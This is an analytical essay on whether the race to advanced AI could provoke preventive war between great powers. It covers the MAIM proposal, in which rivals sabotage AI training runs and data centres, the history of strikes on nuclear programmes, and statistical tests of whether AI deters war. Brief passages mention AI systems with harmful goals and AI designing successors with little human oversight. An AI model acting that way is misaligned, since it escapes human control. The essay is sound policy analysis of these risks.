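An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, concludes that the threat of mutual destruction stops deterring attacks once leaders consider losing sovereignty worse. That goes too far if it means that nuclear weapons would have no effect. If an attack had a 50 percent chance of causing nuclear war, a government would attack only if it thought being overtaken in AI was more than half as bad as nuclear war. But fear of being overtaken could make a government accept a higher risk of nuclear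 war than it would accept for territory.

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider how the United States could calm this fear by convincing other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, which the paper calls "trampling". The paper identifies two obstacles. First, breaking a promise might harm the United States today but do it little harm once AI has made it far richer and stronger. Second, even if the current government is sincere, it may change its mind once it has that much power, or its successors may not share its intentions.

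Patell and Guest are more hopeful if the rival is uncertain. The rival may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is about to get one, or that the United States would use it for conquest. If it gives each of these a 50 percent chance, assuming the previous ones are true, it estimates its risk of being conquered at one in eight. Restraint then has to reduce a modest risk rather than eliminate a certain one, and perhaps only until the rival catches up.

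### Which side would attack?

Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash of RAND have made the most systematic attempt to estimate the danger. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, they ask whether the prospect of AGI could tempt governments into war. In the later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, they analyse three scenarios and conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They also find that a government is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one.

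According to work quoted in *Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025), four things matter most: the kind of power shift leaders expect, how well an attack would work, what the attacker would lose, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. The model above includes the first three. The fourth affects how bad waiting would be.

A country with a monopoly on AGI may attack because it has an advantage to lose and can attack more effectively than a country that is behind, even though the country that is behind has more to fear. In the model, a country whose monopoly gives it an 80 percent chance of winning a war at a cost of 0.1 attacks if it expects that chance to fall by just over 3 percentage points in a year. That is less than half the shift needed in the first example. The country with the monopoly also knows from experience what AGI can do, while a government trying to stop a rival's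 project would have to act on a forecast.

Burdette and Demelash think an attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be rapid and the first mover's lead to last. Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, points out that teaching leaders how powerful AI could become may make them better prepared but also more willing to attack.

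### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang made the best-known case that the threat of attack could be stabilising, in their 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy*. They called the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with mutual assured destruction. They argued that if one great power tries to gain dominance through AI, its rivals will sabotage the project by secretly corrupting a training run or, if necessary, physically damaging data centres. They expected governments to refrain from trying because they know this.

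Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy breaks the argument into three premises, taking the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, gives each a rough probability, assuming that the ones before it hold:

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| China expects American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless | 70% |
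| China responds with attacks that delay American AI by at least six months | 60% |
| The United States backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% |

Multiplying these gives about a 25 percent chance that MAIM describes what will happen. The same numbers imply a 42 percent chance that China carries out damaging attacks, and a 17 percent chance that it does so and the United States refuses to back down. Many of these attacks would be cyberattacks, so the 17 percent is not the probability of a war, but it is uncomfortably large compared with the 25 percent. Full deterrence would mean that the United States foresaw the attacks and did not race. Delaney mentions this possibility but does not estimate its probability.

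Delaney's figures are guesses. Much of the debate is about whether governments can see what a rival is doing and act in time, whether sabotage would work, and whether the victim would hold back from serious retaliation.

**Visibility.** Satellites can show how big a data centre is but not which programs it runs. Michael Mazarr of RAND doubts that intelligence on a rival's progress would ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war (Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*). Real bids for dominance are also rare, which raises the share of alarms that are false. If a rival made a bid in 5 percent of years, and intelligence agencies detected 90 percent of those bids but also raised a false alarm in 10 percent of the other years, only about a third of their alarms would be real.

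Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that poor visibility is a danger in any race to superintelligence, and that MAIM includes transparency and inspections to reduce that danger. They add that security at most AI companies is so weak that foreign spies can learn a great deal. The reply is reasonable but incomplete, because false alarms do more harm if governments have promised to act on them.

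**Timing.** Nuclear deterrence has an obvious red line, a nuclear attack. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Delaney, treats this as one reason nuclear deterrence works. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* includes a clearly communicated red line among the standard conditions for deterrence, and argues that MAIM in its current form does not meet those conditions.

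Hendrycks and Khoja propose fully autonomous AI research, in which AI systems design their successors, as a red line worth defending. They add that deterrence often works without a precise line. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a severe enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure, and no rival has tested how severe the attack would have to be. But companies already use AI in AI research, and they could automate more of it gradually, so that no single step seems to justify a war.

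Analysts also disagree about how much time rivals would have to act. David Abecassis argues that autonomous research could produce superintelligence in days or weeks, which would leave rivals no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections are for months or years. If Abecassis is right, rivals would have to attack before autonomous research began, when the evidence of danger was weakest.

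Hendrycks and Khoja think AI projects are easy to sabotage. The most advanced ones need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to bury easily, and their supply chains are fragile. In March 2026, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States. But a great power has many more sites, often deep inside its territory. Mazarr, summarising a critique he wrote with Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller, says neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons.

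A cyberattack on one training run would be easier but might only delay development. If a government values each year at 90 percent of the year before, delaying a permanent loss by six months reduces the loss by about 5 percent in present value, and a two-year delay reduces it by 19 percent. Short delays are therefore worth large risks only if the attacker can use them to catch up or reach an agreement.

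**Limited retaliation.** Delaney describes escalating steps, from cyberattacks to unattributed sabotage, the assassination of researchers, missile strikes, and nuclear explosions high above the United States. Starting with the mildest steps would give both sides time to negotiate. Secret sabotage may also avoid retaliation, because the victim can't be sure who did it. But a government that can't tell sabotage from an accident may blame the wrong country or start to suspect an attack behind every failure.

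Even if governments could sabotage each other's projects safely, the threat might not deter a bid for dominance. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, make this objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote in their reply: stopping an AI project costs about as much as having a rival destroy it. Suppose dominance is worth *V*, sabotage succeeds with probability *q*, and an attack does further damage *D* beyond the loss of the project. A government that would otherwise have to give up its project will race if

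- (1 − *q*) × *V* > *q* × *D*.

Sabotage that works 90 percent of the time deters a bid for dominance only if the further damage is worth more than 11 percent of *V*, the value of dominance. If sabotage works half the time, the damage has to exceed *V*, and a saboteur could hardly call that much damage limited.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM would be useful even against a government determined to race. That government would have to spend money on protecting its data centres, which would slow it down, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. They also reject Rehman and colleagues' charge that threatening sabotage is "unilateral and coercive", arguing that the country pursuing total dominance is the aggressor and that sabotage can be self-defence. These points make a reasonable case for slowing a rival's project. They are less persuasive as an argument for peace, because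 a government with what Hendrycks and Khoja call "ample confirmation" of a rival's hostile intentions also has more reason to fight.

### What governments did about nuclear programmes

Attacks on nuclear programmes are the closest historical comparison. As in a race to build advanced AI, one government feared that another would soon be much more dangerous, and could attack a few expensive facilities before that happened. In a 2010 article in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps found that governments were more likely to attack nuclear programmes, or consider attacking them, when the two countries had fought before, when their foreign policies diverged, and when the country seeking the bomb was highly autocratic.

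China meets all three conditions from Washington's point of view, but the United States meets only the first two from Beijing's, because it is not an autocracy. This fits the finding by Burdette and Demelash slightly better than it fits the usual account of MAIM, in which China is the attacker.

The Allies bombed plants that served Germany's nuclear programme in the Second World War, but they were already fighting Germany. Since then, governments have bombed nuclear programmes only in countries that were not great powers. Israel destroyed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. None of the three countries had nuclear weapons to retaliate with. The United States considered attacking China's programme before China's first test in 1964 but decided not to. It did not attack the Soviet programme either, and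 the Soviet Union did not attack Britain's or France's. Four cases are too few to show that the risk was small. Even if each of these four programmes had faced a 25 percent chance of attack, the chance that none would be attacked would have been about one in three.

The leading AI powers already have nuclear weapons, which makes an open attack on them much more dangerous than the attacks on Iraq, Syria and Iran. But an attacker could begin with hacking, which governments already tolerate to some extent. Governments may also be less sure what they are trying to prevent than they were with nuclear programs. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* ("Geopolitical risks in a race to AGI") draws on the same nuclear history and concludes that this uncertainty could either increase the pressure to attack or discourage leaders from taking a great risk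 to stop an unclear danger.

Hendrycks and Khoja themselves compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. The comparison is awkward for a theory of deterrence, because the threat of attack did not persuade Iran to give up the programme. The United States attacked, and within a year it was fighting a much larger war with Iran.

### Should AI projects be easy or hard to attack?

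MAIM requires AI projects to remain vulnerable, so Hendrycks and Khoja advise governments against protecting them so heavily that rivals see it as a drastic escalation. Several RAND researchers instead recommend reducing that vulnerability. Burdette and Demelash suggest dispersing, hardening and duplicating data centres so that AGI development doesn't depend on a few exposed sites. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose making the whole American AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons. They aim to avoid a disaster whatever course the race takes, rather than to win or slow it.

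Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence, because it relies on each side being able to strike first. He proposes a "Resilient Equilibrium", in which the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, watch each other closely, keep up with each other's progress, and protect their societies against misuse of AI and loss of control over it.

In the preventive war model, protection helps by raising an attacker's expected losses and lowering its chance of success. But it may remove the attacker's least violent options. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that Russia, for example, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting a rival's AI project or stealing the results. Protection is therefore safest if the weaker side is not desperate, which means combining it with the kind of reassurance that Mazarr, or Patell and Guest, propose. Without that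 reassurance, protection could look like preparation for a bid for dominance.

Root (2026) uses game theory in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* to examine whether the United States and China would choose to cooperate. Root starts with a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, though both would be better off if they cooperated. In this game, cooperation brings the most economic growth, but the countries end up sabotaging each other. The result gets worse when Root adds powerful new weapons, repeated rounds or the option of striking first.

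The effect of repeated rounds is surprising, since repetition often helps players cooperate by letting them punish bad behaviour later. A plausible explanation is that the winner of an early round of the AI race might become too strong to punish.

Root finds that cooperation becomes possible when the model includes growing risks to both countries from misuse, proliferation and AI systems with harmful goals. To illustrate with invented payoffs, suppose each country gets 3 points if both cooperate and 2 if both compete, and that if only one competes, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. Each country then gains 1 point by competing, whatever the other does. Now suppose each country that competes adds a 10 percent chance of a disaster that would take *X* points from each. Competing still gains a country 1 point, but it also brings an expected loss of 0.1 × *X*, so both countries should cooperate if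 *X* is more than 10.

This works only if both governments believe in the disaster. If only one does, it has a stronger reason for sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja say that even a country's allies would have cause for grave concern if it let AI systems design their successors with little human oversight.

### Is a faster race safer?

Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree on this question in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. Kreps thinks a quick, visible move to AGI would be safer than the long, ambiguous period she fears. She compares that period to the early nuclear era, when uncertainty contributed to repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Once AGI exists, she expects it to help governments forecast how a blockade or sanctions might escalate, and even rivals with separate systems might agree more closely about the likely consequences.

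Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, thinks speed itself is dangerous. Companies in a hurry take less care over safety. In 2025 they typically gave outside testers days or weeks with a new model, while two years earlier they had sometimes held models back for many months. Cold War governments had years to develop ideas like mutual assured destruction and to build contacts between their armed forces, but if AI can change the strategic situation in weeks, a government may believe it has almost no time left to attack successfully.

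They disagree partly because the total risk of war depends on both the length of the ambiguous period and the risk in each year. If the risk is a constant 1 percent per year, shortening the period from twenty years to ten cuts the total risk from 18 to 10 percent. But if faster progress more than doubles the yearly risk, the shorter period is more dangerous. The preventive war model suggests that it could, since a shift in power that causes no war over four years can cause one if it happens in a single year.

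Kreps's argument also depends on governments being able to see roughly how capable a rival's systems are, for example from published tests and the amount of computing power in use. Brundage has good reason to question this, because a competitive race gives companies and governments reasons to hide that information. Without it, a faster race would shorten the dangerous period but make each year of it more confusing. Kreps also put full AGI 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage expected computers to do almost every valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. Progress since then has been much closer to Brundage's timetable.

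### How far ahead is the United States?

A sudden shift in power would be more likely if one country pulled far ahead in AI, but published measures show the United States and China close together. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best open model, meaning one anyone can download, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. That open model was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the strongest closed models are American. In October, the research group Epoch AI put the gap between open and closed models at six to seven months in cybersecurity.

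Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail* claims that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's technological advantage in the 1991 Gulf War, when it lost 31 tanks and Iraq lost more than 3,000. If that is right, a lead of three to seven months is too small to be decisive at the current pace. Such a lead would matter more if AI began to speed up its own development. If research became ten times as fast, a three-month lead would contain as much progress as two and a half years do now.

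Critics point out that the two countries are only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a country that fully automated AI research could turn a small lead into an overwhelming one. Mazarr instead expects many small steps, with AI becoming superhuman at different times in different fields and new discoveries taking years to test and manufacture. His view fits physical weapons better than hacking. Attackers can use a new hacking ability almost at once, and the AI Security Institute's tests showed that this ability can rise sharply from one model to the next.

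In the model, only a change in the balance creates a reason for preventive war, so a steady gap would not create one, however large it was. Suppose each extra month of American lead lowered China's chance of winning a war by 1 percentage point. With the figures from the first example, the lead would have to grow from three months to about eleven within a year before China would attack.

Published comparisons might not reveal such a change in time. They cover released models, while the leading laboratories have stronger unreleased ones. They also don't show how much computing power each country could use to run its models, or how well its armed forces could use those models. Mazarr notes that most reports on official Chinese thinking describe a gradual competition, in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. As long as Chinese leaders think this way, a small American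 lead is unlikely to provoke an attack, even if the unreleased models are further ahead than the published gap suggests.

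## How many years of peace would show that AI deters war?

The number of years of peace needed to show that advanced AI deters great power war depends mainly on how often great powers would have fought without it. The rarer such wars already are, the less we can learn about AI's effect from a decade, or even a century, of peace after it spreads. People will be tempted to credit AI for that peace anyway, as many have credited nuclear weapons.

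### How long the post-war pattern would have to last

Clauset made the best-known calculation of this kind for war in general. He wanted to know when the relative quiet since the Second World War would become too unusual to be luck. He proceeded as follows:

1. Continue the simulated histories past 2003, with a new war starting every 1.91 years on average and no change in how large wars tend to be.
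2. Continue the real record at its post-war pace of one large war (at least 26,625 battle deaths) every 12.8 years.
3. Find the year in which 95 percent of the simulated histories have had more large wars than the real one.

In an interview with Nautilus, Clauset said the peace since World War II would have to last another 100 to 140 years to become a statistically significant trend. Even if there had been no large wars anywhere after 2003, the wait would have been only a few decades shorter.

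The wait seems surprisingly long, since large wars were twice as common before 1940. One reason is that his running totals begin in 1823. By 2003 the real total was 24 large wars, matching the average for the simulated histories, because the frequent wars of 1914 to 1939 offset the quiet that followed. The real total therefore falls behind only after 2003. A test that counted only from the 1940s would finish sooner, but it would leave out the worst years on record.

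Clauset attributes part of the delay to the small number of large wars. He told Nautilus that a model might need less time if it included where wars happened, who fought them and why. Cirillo and Taleb argue that 60 years without a conflict that causes at least 5 million casualties is far too short to show a decline, because the average gap between such conflicts is 93 years.

### What size of change could a test detect?

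Clauset projected when one particular pattern would become statistically significant. A more general approach is to calculate a test's statistical power, which is how often it would detect a real change of a given size. Spagat and colleagues did this for their test of whether wars became rarer after 1950. They assumed that wars had become less frequent by a given percentage, then calculated how often 61 years of data would contain few enough wars for the decline to be statistically significant.

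They estimate that wars above the median size occurred at a rate of 0.59 a year before any slowdown. At that rate, 36 wars would be expected in 61 years, and the count would have to be below 25 for the drop to be statistically significant. If wars became 30 percent rarer, the average count would be just over 25, so the test would miss the change slightly more often than not. They found that the test would probably detect a slowdown of 40 or 50 percent, even for somewhat rarer wars. It would probably miss a slowdown of 10 or 20 percent even with 1.5 wars a year, the rate for wars of all sizes in the nineteenth century.

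A technology that prevented one war in five would be extremely valuable, but six decades of data on every conventional war would probably not be enough to detect its effect. Great power wars are much rarer, so an effect of the same size on them would be even harder to detect.

### How likely is a great power war now?

To apply this reasoning to AI, we need to estimate the yearly risk of a great power war if AI had no effect. Major powers fought one war every 14.4 years from 1816 to 1945, a rate of about 7 percent a year, but most forecasters think the risk is now much lower.

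In 80,000 Hours' *Great power war*, Stephen Clare puts the chance of a great power war before 2050 at about one in three, with a plausible range of 10 to 50 percent. He starts from a historical rate of two such wars per century. Levy's list has 64 such wars since 1495, so Clare's figure presumably covers only the bigger ones. In a separate calculation, Clare allows for the possibility that major wars have become less likely and gets a 45 percent chance of one over 77 years.

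The forecasting platform Metaculus combines the predictions of its users. In *Will there be a "World War Three" before 2050?*, about 3,300 forecasters give a 22 percent chance of a war that kills more than 10 million people and involves countries with a large share of the world's economy or population. In *Will there be a US-China war before 2035?* (MetaculusOutlooks and TomL 2021), 575 forecasters gave a 15 percent chance, and in *Will there be a US-Russia war before 2050?* (Metaculus-Partners and Stevens 2021), 406 forecasters gave 10 percent.

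If the probability of at least one war in *T* years is *P*, the average yearly rate is −ln(1 − *P*) / *T*. This puts the forecasts on the same scale:

| Forecast | Chance | Approximate rate per year |
|---|---|---|
| US–Russia war before 2050 | 10% | 0.4% |
| Clare's adjusted historical rate | 45% in 77 years | 0.8% |
| World War Three before 2050 | 22% | 1% |
| Clare's overall estimate, before 2050 | 33% (10–50%) | 1.5% (0.4–2.6%) |
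| US–China war before 2035 | 15% | 1.8% |
| Next great power war, median forecast | 50% by April 2045 | 3.6% |

The last row has an odd history. Barnett (2020), in *When will be the next "Great Power" war?*, asked when any two of the world's top ten military spenders would next be at war. Metaculus resolved the question as 21 April 2024, probably because Ukraine's wartime spending had lifted it into the top ten, where Russia already was. By that definition a "great power war" is already under way, although almost no historian would call it one. A replacement question defines great powers by economic output, population or a permanent seat on the UN Security Council. Its median forecast was April 2045 when only 19 people had answered.

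The forecasts are also inconsistent. A group of 60 forecasters gave a 15 percent chance of a US–China war before 2050, the same chance the larger group gave for a war before 2035. Both can be right only if there is no risk between 2035 and 2050. Clare thinks the next great power war would probably cause fewer than a million casualties. But if World War Three has a yearly risk of 1 percent and most great power wars are much smaller, the yearly risk of any great power war must be above 2 percent.

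A deeper problem is that these forecasts already include what people believe about AI. Metaculus lists the approach of AGI among the reasons for expecting a third world war. Its question *Five years after AGI, will there have been a World War III?* has a forecast of 10 percent, or about 2 percent a year, twice the rate for the period to 2050. Forecasters may expect AGI to raise the risk, but only 36 people answered this question, and they may not be the same people who made the forecast to 2050.

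One percent a year is a reasonable round number for the baseline risk of a serious great power war, but the true figure could easily be less than half or more than three times that.

### Three divided by the annual risk

Suppose there are no great power wars at all once AI is widespread. If the yearly rate λ has not changed, the chance of *T* peaceful years is e^(−λ*T*). For this to fall to 5 percent, λ × *T* has to reach 3, so

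- the peace must last about 3 / λ years.

For a war risk of 1 percent a year, the required observation period is 300 years. If one war broke out in that time, it would grow to about 474 years.

Even 300 years would be too short to test most claims about AI, because a technology can deter many wars without deterring all of them. If AI halved an annual risk of 1 percent, the chance of 300 years without a war would be only 22 percent, so we would usually fail to detect a large benefit. To detect a halving more reliably, we would have to wait until the old rate predicted about 20 wars. Twelve or fewer would then be statistically significant, and a halved rate would produce that few about 80 percent of the time.

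| Yearly risk without AI | Years of unbroken peace needed to reject "no effect" | Years needed to detect a halving |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 43 | 290 |
| 3.6% | 83 | 560 |
| 2% | 150 | 1,000 |
| 1% | 300 | 2,000 |
| 0.4% | 750 | 5,000 |

Only the two shortest waits, 43 and 83 years of unbroken peace, could end within the lifetime of anyone alive today. The 83-year figure relies on a forecast by 19 people. The 43-year figure uses the rate of war from before 1945, but most people who hope AI will deter war mean that it will improve on the present, when nuclear weapons and other factors may already restrain the great powers.

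The table also assumes that we know the baseline rate exactly. The 7 percent rate comes from nine wars in 130 years, and allowing for the uncertainty in that estimate raises the wait from 43 years to 51. The rate since 1945 is far less certain, because there has been at most one great power war, in Korea. If we count Korea, we would need about 1,500 more years of peace before the chance that the only war fell in the first 81 years, assuming a constant rate, dropped below 5 percent. If we don't count it, the baseline period has no great power wars, so no length of further peace could be a significant improvement.

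AI might instead change how large wars become. If AI raised Clauset's exponent from 1.53 to 1.70, the share of wars above his threshold that reach the size of the Second World War would fall from 1.6 to about 0.4 percent, preventing nearly three-quarters of wars that large. An 80 percent chance of detecting this change would require around 80 wars above the threshold. At about 28 such wars per century, that would take nearly three centuries, and most of those wars would not be between great powers.

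### What ten or thirty years could tell us

Statistical significance is a demanding standard, and governments have to act on weaker evidence. A Bayes factor measures evidence of any strength. It is the number of times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under another. Suppose AI multiplies the yearly risk λ by some number *r*, and *k* wars begin in *T* years. The Bayes factor for this hypothesis against "AI has no effect" is

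- *r*^*k* × e^((1 − *r*) × λ × *T*).

If AI halves the risk, *r* is 0.5. With a baseline of 1 percent and ten years of peace, the formula gives e^0.05, or 1.05. Someone who began by thinking that "AI halves the risk" and "AI has no effect" were equally likely should now put the first at 51 percent. The same formula gives the following results for longer periods without a war:

| Years of peace | For "AI halves the risk" | For "AI removes the risk" | Against "AI doubles the risk" | Against "AI multiplies the risk by ten" |
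|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.05 to 1 | 1.1 to 1 | 1.1 to 1 | 2.5 to 1 |
| 30 | 1.2 to 1 | 1.3 to 1 | 1.3 to 1 | 15 to 1 |
| 100 | 1.6 to 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 8,100 to 1 |

Thirty years of peace would be strong evidence, by 15 to 1, that AI had no effect on the risk of great power war rather than making it ten times as likely. But it would be almost no evidence that AI had made war less likely. Peace would have to last 540 years to favor "AI halves the risk" over "no effect" by the same ratio.

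The asymmetry exists because AI can't lower the risk of war below zero but could raise it many times over. If the risk is 1 percent a year, a perfect deterrent lowers it by only 1 percentage point, while a tenfold increase adds 9 points. Thirty years of peace would be only slightly more surprising at an annual risk of 1 percent than at zero, but very surprising at 10 percent.

Suppose someone starts out thinking that AI is equally likely to halve the risk of great power war, leave it unchanged or multiply it by ten. After thirty peaceful years, the probability that AI halves the risk should rise from 33 to 52 percent, while the probability of a tenfold increase should fall from 33 to 3 percent. This is only weak evidence that AI deters war, because almost all of the rise comes from the tenfold increase becoming less likely, which also raises the probability of no effect from 33 to 45 percent.

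Smaller harms are as hard to detect as benefits. If AI doubled the annual risk of a great power war from 1 to 2 percent, the chance of such a war within fifty years would rise from 39 to 63 percent. Yet fifty years of peace would be only 1.6 times as likely without the doubling as with it. It would take 150 years of peace to reject the doubling at the 5 percent level.

These figures depend on the baseline. If the risk without AI is only 0.4 percent a year, thirty years of peace is evidence of about 3 to 1 against a tenfold increase, instead of 15 to 1. If the risk is 3.6 percent, ten years is enough for about 25 to 1. A simpler approach is to drop the baseline and calculate which levels of risk a period of peace rules out. At the 5 percent significance level, ten years without a war rules out an average risk above 30 percent a year, and thirty years rules out anything above 10 percent.

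Even if the average risk of war over a decade is low, the last year could still be dangerous, for example if a government becomes convinced that its rival is about to build superintelligence. The average also gives no information about how destructive a war would be.

### What one war would tell us

A war would be more informative than a peaceful year, but less informative than most people would think at the time. With a baseline risk of 1 percent a year, the chance of at least one great power war in ten years is 9.5 percent if AI has no effect and 18 percent if AI doubles the risk. A war within ten years would therefore favour doubling over no effect by 1.9 to 1. Someone who had thought these two equally likely should then be only about two-thirds sure of the doubling. The war would also favour a tenfold increase over no effect by 6.6 to 1, and no effect over a halving of the risk by about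 2 to 1.

Exactly two wars in the decade would favour a doubling of the rate of war over no change by 3.6 to 1, and a tenfold increase over no change by about 40 to 1. But great power wars tend to cluster, and if the first war helped cause the second, the two together should count as little more evidence than one.

Historians would judge AI's role in a third world war from archives as well as from a formula. The archives would give them much better evidence about why that war began, but not about how many other wars AI had prevented.

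### One world, changing all the time

These calculations all assume that AI is the only thing that might change the risk of war and that its effect stays the same. Both assumptions are false, so the real waiting times are longer, and some questions could not be answered however long we waited.

Medical researchers can detect a small reduction in a rare risk by giving a drug to thousands of people and withholding it from thousands of others. Watching 200 worlds with AI for ten years each would teach us as much as watching one for 2,000 years, and a set of worlds without AI would supply the baseline. But there is only one world, and its leading powers are getting advanced AI within months of each other. Researchers could compare pairs of countries instead, but the research on nuclear weapons ended up depending on a handful of rivalries. Researchers who want results within their lifetimes have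 to study something more common than war, such as crises.

With no comparison group, it is hard to separate AI's effect from the effects of other changes. Clauset lists several developments that could make war more likely, including the unravelling of alliances, democracies turning into autocracies, and weaker economic ties. Metaculus's reasons for expecting a third world war include AI, rising military spending in every region, and China's support for Russia's arms industry. If AI halved the risk of war while the other changes doubled it, the rate would stay the same and a test would detect no effect. A long enough peace would also produce a statistically significant result if AI did nothing but relations between China and the United States improved, and people might then credit AI for the peace.

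Clauset adds that the forces that prevent war in the short run may encourage it later. Globalisation, for example, creates trade that gives countries a reason to avoid war, but it may also feed a nationalist backlash. Similarly, AI defences that made invasion hopeless for twenty years could make governments confident enough to take risks they would otherwise avoid.

AI is also changing much faster than evidence about war can accumulate. Military AI systems in 2026 can do things that those of 2022 could not, and there is no reason to expect the pace to slow enough for a 300-year study. Suppose each generation of military AI lasts five years before another with different effects replaces it. At a baseline risk of 1 percent a year, five years of peace favours "this generation halves the risk" over "no effect" by 1.03 to 1. Combining evidence from many generations helps only if they all affect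 the risk in the same way.

The yearly risk of war may well change as AI develops. Sarah Kreps, for instance, expects the years before AGI to be dangerous and the years after it to be calmer. Suppose she is right, and the risk is, say, 3 percent a year for ten years and 0.5 percent a year for the next forty. Over the fifty years, the expected number of wars is 0.5 and the chance of no war is 61 percent, the same as with a constant risk of 1 percent a year. A historian in the 2070s who knew only that the peace had held could not tell whether AI had tripled the risk and then cut it to half its original level, or had made no difference.

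## What could test the claim sooner, and what have such tests found?

Detecting a halving in the rate of great power wars from the wars alone would take 2,000 years. Researchers can get results within years, and sometimes within hours, by studying crises, decisions in simulated crises, the spread of a weapon from country to country, or forecasts. But they must then also assume that whatever changes one of these substitutes changes the risk of war in the same direction.

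### Counting crises instead of wars

A proxy outcome is a more frequent event that researchers measure in place of a rare one. If the great powers have about two military crises a year, researchers would expect about twenty in a decade, enough to detect if the rate halved.

Counting smaller events can be badly misleading, though. *The Frequency of Wars* (Harrison and Wolf, 2011) claimed that wars were becoming more frequent. It counted the pairs of countries in conflict each year from 1870 to 2001 and found that the number grew by about 2 percent a year, a thirteenfold increase overall. But its source, a catalogue of militarized disputes that accompanies the Correlates of War data, includes cases in which a country only displayed its forces.

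The number of countries also grew as empires broke up, so the number of possible pairs rose from about 1,000 to more than 17,000. The chance that any given pair was in conflict showed no trend and was lower at the end of the period than in the 1870s. Harrison and Wolf thought the total number of disputes still mattered because all these countries share one planet. That is reasonable, but the total doesn't measure how readily governments fight.

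Gleditsch and Pickering (2014) replied in *Wars are becoming less frequent* that most of these disputes were nothing like wars. Of the 1,553 disputes that the catalogue classes as a "use of force", one level below war, only 313 had any recorded deaths. That category includes Canada's seizure of four American fishing boats in May 1997, after talks about salmon quotas broke down. The captains paid a fine and got their boats back.

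The catalogue's rules for separating one dispute from another also give little weight to the worst conflicts. They count the Second World War as one dispute and the quarrel over the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea as 12. Counting pairs of countries, as Harrison and Wolf did, gives a large war more weight but includes pairs that never fought each other, such as Finland and the United States, which were on opposite sides in the Second World War.

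When Gleditsch and Pickering used data on actual wars, they found a decline, with no new or continuing war between states from 2004 to 2010. A separate catalogue of international crises also showed a decline. But the downward slope of a straight line fitted to the number of wars was not statistically significant. The decline was clearer when they fitted curves that could rise and fall. Their data also end well before the recent increase in conflicts between states.

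A study of AI that relied on counts of disputes could make a similar mistake. Cheap drones make it easier to cross a border, and AI surveillance makes crossings easier to detect. If a country went from detecting half of all incursions to detecting 90 percent, its records would show an 80 percent increase in incursions even if its rivals had changed nothing.

Even a perfect count of crises would not measure how likely each one is to become a war. Suppose AI cuts the number of crises from two a year to one, but faster decisions raise the chance of war in each from 0.5 to 2 percent. The annual risk of war then doubles from 1 to 2 percent. Researchers would probably notice the fall in crises within ten years and might conclude that AI was making war less likely. They could also make the opposite mistake if the stability-instability paradox holds, because a technology that prevents major wars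 could then cause more small crises.

Researchers could instead measure a step between a crisis and a war, such as the share of disputes in which someone dies. In the dispute data, that share is about 20 percent among disputes involving the use of force. But detecting a fall from 20 to 10 percent would take about 200 disputes before the change and 200 after it. At two disputes a year, that would require a century of data before the change and another century after it. Including disputes between smaller countries would speed this up, but their behaviour may be a poor guide to that of nuclear-armed great powers.

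### What people do in simulated crises

Because there are few real crises to study, experiments use fictional ones. In one of the simplest, reported in *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) randomly divided 28 people with military experience into seven teams and gave each team 30 minutes to plan a response to a fictional country shooting down an American reconnaissance plane. Four teams learned that the plane was a drone, and the other three learned that all four of its crew had died.

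None of the four drone teams recommended a military strike, but all three teams with a crewed plane did. Seven teams is a very small sample, but the result is hard to dismiss as luck. If the type of plane made no difference and three teams were going to recommend strikes anyway, there was a 1 in 35 chance that they would be the three with the crewed plane.

The players' discussions help explain the difference. Players who had lost a drone joked about it, and one team agreed that "We are not going to war over a Predator." They still worried about looking weak, so they proposed responses such as sanctions, fighter escorts and shows of force. A survey of 158 American officers similarly found that they favoured stronger retaliation for the loss of a crewed plane than for the loss of a drone, even when the pilot survived.

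This is good evidence that losing a drone provokes less retaliation than losing a crew. It is weaker evidence that drones make war less likely, because a government that expects a mild response may be more willing to shoot. Lin-Greenberg found signs of this in another wargame. In a later book, *The Remote Revolution* (2025), he concludes that drones make conflict more frequent but less likely to escalate. Whether drones make the world safer overall depends on which effect is larger, and a few wargames are not enough to determine that.

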